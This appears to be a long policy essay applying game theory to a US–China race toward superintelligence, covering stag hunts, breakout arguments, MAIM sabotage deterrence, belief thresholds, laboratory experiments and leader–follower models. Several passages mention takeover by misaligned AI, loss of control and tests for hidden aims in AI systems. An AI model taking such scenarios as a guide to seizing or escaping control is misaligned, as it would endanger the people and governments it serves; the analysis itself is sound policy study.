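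Tan's players face only the first comparison, because he treats the opponent's acceleration as the default. He says so when he contrasts his game with the one by Abraham and colleagues, which takes place before the race begins. The disagreement is therefore about whether two countries can still agree to stop once they are racing. Nothing in the technology prevents this until one of them deploys, but Tan's model gives them no way to stop together.

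Tan's remedies also change the payoffs. One is to make whoever deploys liable for damage of up to 2D, the loss to both players combined, though it is hard to see who would collect damages between two great powers. The other is to share the prize, which makes coming second less bad. Tan thinks verification could slow the development phase but would leave the last stage open to a sudden breakout, and that prize-sharing could stabilize that last stage. Sharing the prize has the same effect as raising B in the RAND model.

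### Breakout, and the lack of any reply to it

Leopold Aschenbrenner's case against a treaty concerns that last stage. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part IIId of *Situational Awareness*, he imagines billions of automated scientists compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 lives, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. He adds that if AI systems rapidly improved their successors, a few months might be enough, even against a country with nuclear weapons, because the leader could locate and disable that country's submarines and mobile launchers.

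He argues that any government that feared AI enough to want a treaty would also see how much it could gain by winning the race, and so would be tempted to abandon the treaty. He would rather see the United States and its allies keep a comfortable lead and use part of it for safety, for instance by delaying for six months at a critical point.

Aschenbrenner mentions both the incentive to break out and the fear that others will do so, but the two motives imply different games. If a country would break out even when it was sure its rival would not, then T > R and it is in a prisoner's dilemma. A country that would break out only from fear is in a stag hunt with a very low S, and early warning of a rival's breakout might be enough to hold it back.

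NIPP (2026), an American national security think tank, expects Communist Party members to make sure that nobody in China obeys the rules. It adds that China knows it is behind in hardware and in the most capable models, and so would gain by slowing everyone else while it speeds up. If that is right, building trust would achieve nothing without penalties, or inspections strict enough to rule out secret racing.

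The best reply to Aschenbrenner builds on his own expectation that a hurried "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better ones, will be extremely hard to control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a decisive advantage requires some group of people to remain in control of the leading systems. A faster explosion produces a larger lead but makes it less likely that anyone controls those systems. A country that breaks out alone bears that risk, which lowers T, but whether T falls below R depends on q*.

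A second reply is that the lead might not be decisive. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), argues that AGI is unlikely to give anyone a reliable way to disarm a nuclear power. An attacker could not rehearse such a strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that military strength depends on large numbers of weapons, which factories may be slow to produce while robotics lags behind. Aschenbrenner also thought that China could easily steal the leading American models. If he was right, an American breakout would gain little, though a Chinese one could begin with a stolen model.

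Hunter Ash objects that building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. This implies that a country that has held back cannot respond to a breakout, because if its rival secretly builds a system that works as intended, it is too late to start building its own.

Ash is right about retaliation, and that makes S very low. But in a stag hunt, a country that could race alone holds back because its own AI might escape its control, a danger that exists whether or not its rival can retaliate. Ash's two premises also fit together poorly. Building and using the system are one act only when the builder cannot control it, but he most fears a rival that can. Such a rival could choose whether to use its system, as the United States could when it alone had the atomic bomb. That would still frighten everyone else and give them a reason to try to stop the project before it is finished.

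### The wider case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the standard argument for racing leaves out most of the dangers. They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe: takeover by a misaligned system, misuse of a system that obeys its owner, preventive war, a cascade of smaller disruptions, and a gradual, unintended handover of power to AI. Technical work on alignment, which means making AI act as its designers intend, removes only the first. The others require laws, treaties and public debate, which a race would leave little time for.

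They add that much safety research consists of tests for dangerous abilities or hidden aims. A developer that cannot risk stopping has little use for a test showing that it should. The usual reply is that faster progress gives safety researchers better systems to study, but it would also give them less time with each one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum finally raise R, the payoff for mutual restraint, from 3 to 5, because cooperation and perhaps deterrence would limit these risks and could ease military tension. With T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, this gives a stag hunt in which restraint is the better choice for each side if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to show restraint too. They warn against reading much into their numbers beyond their order. The size of the increase is the weakest part of the table because it assumes that cooperation works, which someone who favours racing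 doubts.

They decline to say what a country should do if its rival were certain to race. They think no rival is certain to race, and that a country makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. Writing in mid-2025, they saw little sign of an actual race to AGI between governments, and feared that talk of a race could start one.

### Sabotage as a weapon and as a threat

A country can get ahead by holding its rival back as well as by racing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but sabotage is the better policy for each country whatever the other does, so each sabotages the other.

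That result requires T > R, meaning that a country prefers sabotaging a cooperative rival to cooperating with it. Concern about relative position can produce this preference. Suppose both countries grow by 4 if they cooperate and by 1 if they sabotage each other, while a lone saboteur grows by 3 and its victim by 0. A government that cares only about its own growth faces a stag hunt. If it also subtracts half of its rival's growth from its own score, mutual cooperation scores 2 and lone sabotage scores 3, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. (These figures are illustrative, not Root's.) Anything that makes governments care less about relative position, such as a danger that threatens both, moves the game back towards the stag hunt.

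Later versions of Root's model add "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, then repeated play, then pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes the rivalry worse, even repeated play, which helps cooperation in many other games. The final version adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology to others. These risks could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. This is a narrower result than a slowdown, because two countries could cooperate on nonproliferation while still competing with each other.

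In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to deter a race to superintelligence. They named the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that no rational state would let a rival build a technology that could dominate it. The state would first try covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and as a last resort physical attacks on data centres. They conclude that if each country expects the other to sabotage any rush to build superintelligence, neither will attempt one. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, gives a second motive for such attacks, because a rival that loses control of its superintelligence is as much of a threat as one that keeps control.

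The threat of sabotage lowers the payoff for racing alone (T), because the racer may lose its project, and raises the payoff for holding back alone (S), because that country can now stop its rival. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's original prisoner's dilemma, T = 4 and S = 0, while each country gets R = 3 if both hold back and P = 2 if both race. Suppose, for illustration, that a restrained country stops a lone racer with probability s, and that both then end up with 2. T becomes 4 − 2s and S becomes 2s. Once s is above one half, T is below R and the game is a stag hunt. If s is 75 per cent, T is 2.5 and S is 1.5, so a country needs to be at least 50 per cent sure that its rival will hold back for holding back to be rational.

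This calculation assumes that countries attack only real racers. If there is also a probability f that a false alarm wrecks a mutual slowdown and leaves both with 2, R falls to 3 − f. Restraint is then the better reply to restraint only when

f < 2s − 1.

The less often sabotage stops a racer, the more accurate the intelligence behind it must be. The arrangement can survive a false-alarm rate of up to 50 per cent if sabotage works 75 per cent of the time, but only up to 20 per cent if it works 60 per cent of the time.

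Critics have focused on intelligence gathering. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals will find each other's progress harder to see than the three proponents allow. Sarah Kreps, in the collection that includes Fearon's paper, argues that the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Her argument would count against a slowdown that lengthened this period without making rivals' progress clearer. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, answers that competitive pressure itself makes companies and countries cut corners.

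Several features of MAIM could also encourage early strikes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect developers to harden their projects against hackers and spies. If that succeeds, missiles will be the only remaining means of sabotage, and a government that wrongly suspects a secret training run might fire at a data centre and start a nuclear crisis. Karl Mueller, a third contributor to the collection, notes that fear of a decisive weapon can prompt an attack even if the weapon is a fantasy. A country can protect its facilities by hiding them, but a rival may take concealment as a sign of racing. The threat of sabotage also weakens as better chips and algorithms make huge data centres unnecessary, so a government that doubts it will be able to sabotage later has a reason to act while it still can. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis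 in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends MAIM by arguing that building superintelligence creates these tensions with or without a policy of deterrence, and it proposes measures to make the standoff more stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree. They say that a race also raises the risk of nuclear escalation, and that they cannot tell whether racing or deterrence is worse. Deterrence might at least allow more time to reach an agreement.

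The threat of sabotage supports restraint if sabotage reliably stops racers, seldom hits anyone else, and gains the attacker nothing when used against a rival that is holding back. If the attacker does gain, the situation is Root's first game. Both governments would also need to know who is racing, just as they would for a verified slowdown.

Other RAND researchers would rely less on threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the United States better able to withstand whatever AI a rival develops, rather than trying to win the race or restrict its pace. That would raise S without requiring China's consent, making it safer for Washington to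 hold back.

### The models side by side

| Model or argument | Assumption that matters most | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues, low c | Accelerating gains more than the shared cost | Both accelerate |
| Abraham and colleagues, high c | The shared cost exceeds the gain from accelerating | Stag hunt: both hold to the normal pace or both accelerate |
| Tan | The rival is already racing, and the second to deploy gets almost nothing | Both rush to deploy, however large the catastrophe |
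| Aschenbrenner | A lead of months could be permanent | Countries break out of any treaty |
| Ash | A country that held back cannot retaliate | Deterrence fails unless catastrophe is very likely |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, final table | Cooperation greatly reduces the risks | Stag hunt with a low belief threshold |
| Root, first game | Sabotage pays even against a cooperative rival | Mutual sabotage |
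| Root, final version | Shared risks accumulate | Cooperation on nonproliferation becomes possible |
| MAIM | Each side can detect and stop the other's dash | Mutual restraint, with a danger of mistaken or early attacks |

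## How confident each side must be that the other will slow down

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In a stag hunt, restraint is rational only for a state that is confident enough that its rival will also hold back. Two governments that prefer mutual restraint and are willing to reciprocate it can still race if they lack that confidence.

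The catastrophe model shows how much confidence is enough. With W as the gain from winning safely, D as the loss in a catastrophe and q as the chance that the winner loses control, P − S is (1 − q)W and R − T is qD − (1 − q)W. The belief threshold is therefore

p* = (1 − q)W / [(qD − (1 − q)W) + (1 − q)W]

p* = (1 − q)W / (qD).

The following figures are an illustration built on Papenhausen's payoffs, with a catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good (D = 9W):

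| Chance of losing control (q) | Confidence needed (p*) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 18% (2/11) | 50% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% |

When q is at the crossover of 10 per cent, any doubt that the rival will slow down makes racing the better choice. Mutual racing remains risk-dominant until q passes 2/11, or about 18 per cent. More generally, restraint becomes risk-dominant only when q exceeds 2W / (2W + D), which is nearly twice the crossover when D is much larger than W.

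The table's figures apply if losing the race is as bad as winning it is good. If losing is four times as bad as winning is good, the confidence needed at q = 20 per cent rises from 44 to 67 per cent.

The two governments may also disagree about q. Suppose Washington puts it at 20 per cent and Beijing at 12. Washington will then slow down only if it is at least 44 per cent sure that Beijing will too, while Beijing needs to be at least 81 per cent sure of Washington. Washington therefore has to estimate how likely Beijing is to be that confident, and Beijing's confidence depends in turn on what it thinks Washington expects.

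### How a small doubt spreads

The economist Thomas Schelling described in 1960 how two rivals' suspicions of each other can reinforce one another. Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) turned his argument into a model in which two governments each decide whether to build a new weapon.

If neither government builds, both get zero. A government that builds bears a cost c and gains μ if its rival has not built. A government that stays unarmed while its rival builds loses d, which is larger than any possible cost of building. Each government knows its own cost but not its rival's. The cost includes politics and conscience as well as money, so an outsider cannot infer it from a budget. A government whose cost is below μ will build whatever its rival does. Every other government is in a stag hunt and most prefers that neither side build.

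To illustrate how fear spreads, suppose that d = 10, μ = 0.4 and a government's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. Only 5 per cent of governments would always build. But a 5 per cent chance of facing one of them makes building worthwhile for any government with a cost below 0.88, which is 11 per cent of governments. An 11 per cent chance of facing a rival that builds then makes building worthwhile at slightly higher costs. The share that builds rises to 18 per cent, then 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100. Both governments are then certain to build, even though each is 95 per cent sure that the other would have preferred that neither did.

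Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens for any positive μ, however small, if

F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c,

where F(c) is the share of governments with a cost of c or less. They call this the multiplier condition. It means that at every level of cost, there are enough governments with lower costs to frighten the next one into building.

The chain breaks if few governments have costs low enough for a small threat to make them build. If the 95 per cent of governments that do not always build had costs between 4 and 8, none of them would build, because a 5 per cent chance of facing a government that always builds justifies building only up to a cost of 0.88. An arms race therefore requires each side both to suspect that its rival might be hostile and to be very unsure how strongly an ordinary rival prefers restraint.

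The chain also breaks if both sides know one government's payoffs. If everyone knew that Washington's cost was at least 0.88, Washington could accept a 5 per cent risk and hold back. Any Beijing government that did not always build could then count on that and hold back too. So openness on one side alone could help. With AI, the hidden quantity might be each government's estimate of the chance that it will lose control of its own system. A government that thinks this very unlikely has the same incentives as one that always builds.

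Baliga and Sjöström assume that a government can infer nothing about the other's cost from its own. That assumption suits domestic politics better than the danger of AI, since officials in both countries can read the same research and their estimates of the danger will tend to rise and fall together. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme studied correlated estimates like these in 1993, in what economists now call a global game. Each player sees the true payoffs with a small private error. When the errors are small enough, the game has only one equilibrium, in which each player chooses the risk-dominant action in the game it sees.

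In the catastrophe model with D = 9W, a government that puts q below 10 per cent races. One that puts it at 10.5 per cent would need to be about 95 per cent sure that its rival will slow down before doing so itself. But it knows that the rival's estimate is about as likely to be below its own as above it, and could easily be below 10 per cent, so it races too. That gives a government with a slightly higher estimate a reason to race, and the same reasoning applies to each higher estimate up to 18 per cent, where even odds that the rival will slow down are enough. Two governments could therefore both put q at 15 per cent, be almost exactly right, and still race because neither can be sure of the other's estimate.

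The same reasoning can start at the highest levels of danger and work down, making restraint the only equilibrium above 18 per cent. This works only if, at some level of danger, a government would hold back even if its rival were racing. The catastrophe model has no such level short of certain disaster, unless a second racer adds to the danger.

Both theories assume that governments follow a long chain of inference to its end. A government that expected its rivals to think only a step or two ahead would be less afraid. In the numerical example, the share that builds rises from 5 per cent to 18 per cent after two steps and to 27 per cent after three.

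### What promises can achieve

The two governments could try to reassure each other by saying what they think and intend, but in 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a game in which even a great deal of communication does not help the players coordinate.

In a version adapted to AI, racing is the right choice unless a particular danger is real. That is unlikely, and only Washington can find out. If the danger is real, the two countries are in a stag hunt with a threshold of 2/3, and a computer in Washington automatically e-mails Beijing. Beijing's computer confirms receipt, Washington's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

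If Beijing receives nothing, it concludes that the danger is probably not real, and races. If Washington has sent a warning and received no confirmation, either the warning or the reply got lost. The warning is slightly more likely to have been lost, because the reply could get lost only if the warning had arrived. Washington therefore puts the chance that Beijing knows about the danger at just under one half, which is below 2/3, so it races. If Beijing has received the warning but no answer to its reply, it reasons the same way about Washington. The argument repeats at every later message, so both countries race even after twenty messages have arrived.

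Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real people would behave like this after a long exchange. The argument also fails if the threshold is a little below one half. But it shows how both sides knowing something differs from common knowledge, in which each side also knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Abraham and colleagues want any mechanism for coordinating on AGI to rest on common knowledge of the global risks. A statement that both leaders make in the same room comes closer to common knowledge than any number of private messages.

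Robert Aumann, another game theorist, argued in 1990 that a promise to cooperate may carry no information even if it is sure to arrive. In the 4-3-2-0 example, a country that has already decided to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races. It would therefore promise restraint to encourage its rival to hold back. A country that means to hold back would make the same promise, so the rival learns nothing from it.

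Aumann's argument applies whenever T is larger than P. In the catastrophe model, T − P is (1 − q)W, so a side that secretly plans to race always has something to gain from falsely promising to slow down. The argument does not apply to the simplest stag hunt, in which a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does, so a hunter who has decided to hunt hare has no reason to mislead anyone.

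Baliga and Sjöström found a way for talk to help even when every government wants its rival unarmed. Each government first announces that it is a "dove" or a "hawk", and is then free to do as it likes. In the equilibrium they construct, the governments keenest to arm and those least keen both say "dove", while those in between say "hawk". What happens next depends on the pair of messages:

| Messages | What the governments do |
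|---|---|
| Two hawks | Neither builds |
| One hawk, one dove | Both build |
| Two doves | The least keen hold back, and the keenest build |

Governments in the middle group care most about matching their rival, and saying "hawk" guarantees a match. Those least keen to arm care more about keeping the rival unarmed, and saying "dove" gives them the best chance of that. The keenest also say "dove" because they hope to arm against an unarmed rival. When both sides say "dove", each knows that the other is not in the middle group. Fear could spread to the least keen governments only through that group, so it stops.

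Talk works better when fewer governments are of the type that always builds. In the example where 5 per cent are, solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations shows that talk can raise the chance that neither side builds from zero to about 44 per cent. If μ is only 0.006, so that fewer than one government in a thousand always builds, talk can raise that chance to about 88 per cent, though there is still a roughly 9 per cent chance that one government builds while the other stays unarmed.

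History provides examples of all three kinds of government. Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, a pause in the race between Britain and Germany to build battleships. Baliga and Sjöström treat Britain as a sincere dove, which would arm only if Germany rejected the offer, and Germany did reject it. In 1935 Hitler signed an agreement that limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British, but he did not intend to keep it. Ronald Reagan talked like a hawk but concluded successful arms control agreements with the Soviet Union once he was convinced that it would not take advantage of the United States.

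Even in theory, talk may not help, because there is always another equilibrium in which both sides ignore what they hear. If the game is a prisoner's dilemma, each side already knows that the other will arm, and messages cannot change that. Talk about intentions also cannot help if the problem is a faulty warning system that might falsely report a secret training run, though better inspection could. A government can make its promise more believable by doing something that a government secretly racing would be unwilling to do.

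### What people do when they play

The theories disagree about how people will behave when restraint is an equilibrium but a risky one, and economists have tested this in the laboratory. Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck, in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (2001), compared three games with the same threshold. In each, two people who hunted stag together earned 45 points, a lone stag-hunter earned nothing, and hunting stag made sense only for someone at least 80 per cent sure of the other player. Only the value of a hare changed:

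| Game | Hare, if the other hunts stag | Hare, if the other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| High incentive | 35 | 40 |
| Medium incentive | 40 | 20 |
| Low incentive | 42 | 12 |

In the high-incentive game, a player who hunts stag while the other hunts hare earns 40 points less than by hunting hare, compared with 12 points less in the low-incentive game. People played in groups of eight for 75 rounds, each time with a randomly chosen member of the group. They moved more strongly towards hunting hare when a wrong choice lost them more points, although the threshold for hunting stag was 80 per cent in every game.

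So p* alone is not enough to predict what people will do. If W and D both grow tenfold, for example because AI becomes more powerful, p* stays the same but the loss from a misjudgement is ten times as large. The experiment suggests that players would give up on restraint more readily in that case. However, the players learned this over dozens of rounds with changing partners, while two governments would face the same rival throughout and might have very few chances to learn.

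*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is closer to the subject of AI. Its 338 participants, recruited online, played rival companies choosing between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds and nine on average. An unsafe choice moved a company forward 1.5 steps instead of one, and the company further ahead at the end won a prize. The experimenters capped a winner's accumulated risk of losing everything at 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

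Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The opponent's last move was a better predictor. Among players who were level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

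The researchers also worked out which of four simple strategies would be stable. With a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the only stable one was to start safe and then copy the opponent. Two people who both followed that strategy would have stayed safe throughout, but many participants still chose unsafe development.

This pattern fits the idea that fear of the other player matters more than the size of the danger, but the researchers found it after their planned tests had failed, and it does not establish cause and effect. The game is also not a stag hunt. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas losing control of a superintelligence would hurt both countries.

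Exercises with policy experts are more realistic but produce less data. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting edge wanted a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Recommendations also depended on how much time participants thought was left, which depended on how they defined AGI.

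These participants disagreed more about the payoffs than about China's intentions. A rival watching a government divided this way would not know which view would win, and this kind of uncertainty drives Baliga and Sjöström's chain of fear. But the exercises simulated only the American side, so they cannot show how Beijing would have interpreted an American decision to wait.

*How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Restraint raises a rival's estimate of p only if the rival recognises it. The simulated crisis was not about AI, but the same misreading could happen in a slowdown if one side moved its chips into guarded sites to comply and the other took this as preparation for a secret project.

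None of this lets anyone assign a number to p for the two governments. Players in an exercise do not answer to a party, an army or voters, and nothing they decide can destroy their country. A single run also shows only one way a crisis might go. Simulations are better at exposing misunderstandings planners had not thought of than at measuring how often they would occur.

### More than two parties

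Each additional country or company whose restraint is essential raises the confidence needed. Suppose six parties take part in a slowdown, it fails if any one of them races, and the threshold is 2/3, as in the 4-3-2-0 example. Each party then needs to be at least two-thirds sure that all five others will hold back. If the five act independently and each holds back with probability p, the requirement is

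p⁵ ≥ 2/3

p ≥ 0.92.

A party needs about 92 per cent confidence in each of the others, compared with 67 per cent if there were only one other party. The same calculation applies within a country. If China's restraint depended on three laboratories deciding independently, Washington would need about 87 per cent confidence in each of them.

Both assumptions raise the confidence required. If the five other parties always acted alike, for example because they all relied on the same inspectors, 67 per cent confidence in the group would be enough. If the slowdown could survive one cheat among the five, the confidence needed in each party would fall from 92 to about 77 per cent. This is a reason to keep the number of essential parties small, or to design limits that still work if one minor party violates them.

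*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), an experiment by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil, shows how group size can affect coordination. In groups of 14 to 16, each person chose a whole number from 1 to 7. Everyone received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each person therefore earned $1.30 if everybody chose 7 and 70 cents if everybody chose 1. Someone who chose 7 when another person chose 1 earned 10 cents.

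A player deciding between 7 and 1 should choose 7 if there is at least an even chance that everyone else will. This requires 50 per cent confidence in the other player if there is only one, but about 95 per cent confidence in each if there are 14 who choose independently.

In the first round, 31 per cent of the players chose 7, but no group's lowest number was above 4. By the tenth round, 72 per cent chose 1, although every player would have earned nearly twice as much if all had chosen 7. When people played in pairs with the same partner each round, most pairs reached 7.

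## What changes when one country is ahead

Most of the calculations so far treat the two countries as equals. A lead in AI changes what each side gains by racing alone and what deal it would accept. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a follower and works out when each would pause.

### A leader and a follower

Each country chooses once, to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk that the winner loses control of its superintelligence, and pausing carries none. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on that scale. Some of their symbols clash with those of the catastrophe model, so the table uses other letters:

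| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| g | The capability gap, which combines computing power, research progress and economic size; zero at parity |
| a | The winner's advantage, from 0 to 1; a safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − a |
| q | The risk of catastrophe if the winner raced, here 15 per cent |
| D | The loss from a catastrophe, which both countries suffer, measured in safe wins |
| σ | Uncertainty about who will win |

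If both countries make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve:

1 / (1 + e^(−g/σ))

At parity, each country's chance of winning the race is 50 per cent. With σ at 0.1, a capability gap of 0.1 raises the leader's chance to 73 per cent. Safety work slows a country down, so racing against a rival that has paused is equivalent to having an extra 0.15 of capability. At a gap of 0.1, a leader that races alone raises its chance from 73 to 92 per cent. A follower that races alone gains much more, going from 27 to 62 per cent.

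Let h be the chance that the rival wins when both make the same choice. A country will join a mutual pause if

D ≥ (a/q)(1 − e^(−q/σ))h − 1

and it will pause even if its rival races if

D ≥ ((1 − q)a/q)(e^(q/σ) − 1)h − 1.

Take a winner's advantage of 1, so that the loser gets nothing, and keep σ at 0.1. At parity h is 0.5, and the two thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. If a catastrophe is less than 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good, both countries race, which Roussel and colleagues call preemption. Above 8.86 both pause whatever the other does. In between lies the case they call trust, which is a stag hunt. A gap moves these boundaries and can create a fourth case, subversion, in which the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it:

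| Gap | Both race | Trust | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | never | above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | D below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | never | above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | D below 1.35 | never | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |

At a gap of 0.1, the leader will join a mutual pause once D exceeds 0.39, but the follower will join only once D exceeds 2.79. If D is 2, the leader would like both to pause but races because it expects the follower to race. The trust case disappears when the gap passes about 0.134. Beyond that point, the leader is willing to pause alone at a level of danger at which the follower still wants to race.

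The gap also changes how sure each country must be that the other will pause before it should pause itself. Suppose D is 4. At parity, each country needs to be at least 31 per cent sure. At a gap of 0.1, the leader needs to be only about 3 per cent sure and the follower about 49 per cent, so the leader has to provide nearly all the reassurance. Astral Codex Ten expected the side that is behind to be the more willing partner, but that was under an enforced tie, and a pause in this model does not enforce one.

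A "pause" here means developing superintelligence with full precautions. One country still wins, and at a gap of 0.1 the leader wins 73 per cent of the time. The pause is therefore closer to RAND's normal pace of development than to a halt, and a follower that joins it accepts that it will probably lose, though safely. This also explains why pausing is more attractive in this model than in the catastrophe model. With q at 15 per cent and a catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good, a country in the catastrophe model needed 63 per cent confidence in its rival. Here, both countries would pause without any confidence in each other, because a country that pauses alone may still win safely.

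### Does a close race help?

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that the smaller the gap between two rivals, the more sense a truce makes. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts nine and a half miles ahead might sensibly run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race.

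They anticipate the objection that a lead in AI may bring growing returns because better systems speed up further research. They answer that these returns make racing worthwhile for a country already well ahead, but that when the two countries are nearly tied, the first steps forward gain little and the opponent can match them.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas partly support Goldstein and Salib, although their paper says that the temptation to cut corners peaks near parity. At parity, racing is the only outcome until D reaches 1.59. That range is widest at a gap of about 0.13, where it extends until D reaches 3.1. But at parity a mutual race remains possible until D reaches 8.86, because neither country would pause alone. Equal rivals can therefore keep a pause at a lower level of danger than unequal ones, but over a wide range they can also lose it through mistrust.

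If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the follower at a gap of 0.1 will join a mutual pause once D exceeds 1.65 instead of 2.79. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives reasons to expect a smaller advantage: AI development has no clear finish line, competitors will copy what works, and the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds at parity, from 1.59 to 0.76 and from 8.86 to 2.16. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula one country always builds it. A higher σ only makes the outcome depend more on luck and less on sprinting. To represent a real chance that nobody succeeds, the model would need to include that as a separate outcome.

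The value of D for either government is harder to determine. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing opinion polls, the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk that year. *The Selfish Moratorium*, on their blog moralweights, concedes that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs.

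Governments' interest in AI's risks has not been steady, either. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, recall that Vice President Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to discuss AI's opportunities and not its safety. Official interest in the risks revived in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find software flaws and quickly turn them into working attacks. But the alarm was as much about misuse as about loss of control, and D includes only loss of control.

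### How far ahead the United States is

The American lead has been a matter of months. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability, and on that index every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, which collected estimates in May 2026, reports that the US government's testing centre put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put China six to 12 months behind Mythos.

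The lead looks much smaller when measured by test scores. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford University's annual AI Index found a 2.7 per cent difference between the best models of each country. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap on a different measure, used by Bloomberg Intelligence, averaged 10 to 15 per cent over a year and then fell to 6 per cent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent.

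One country's models can be many months behind the other's and still score almost as well, especially on easier tests where both do well. Geopolitechs reports that when people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, the American lead is 28 rating points overall but 46 on expert-level tasks. On one test of software engineering, the best American model scored 79.2 per cent and the best Chinese model 78.8. Results on expert work and long, complex tasks are a better guide to who is ahead in a race for superintelligence, because a country would need AI that can do research to build it.

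China's strength is in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot chose and published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models of 2026 an average of four months behind the best closed ones, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

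These comparisons depend on models that outsiders can test. In the spring Anthropic limited Mythos to its own researchers and selected partners, so a ranking of public models would have missed the most capable American system. Washington can judge fairly well what Chinese companies can do from their open releases, while Beijing has to guess what American companies are holding back. This matters in a stag hunt because the follower needs more confidence than the leader.

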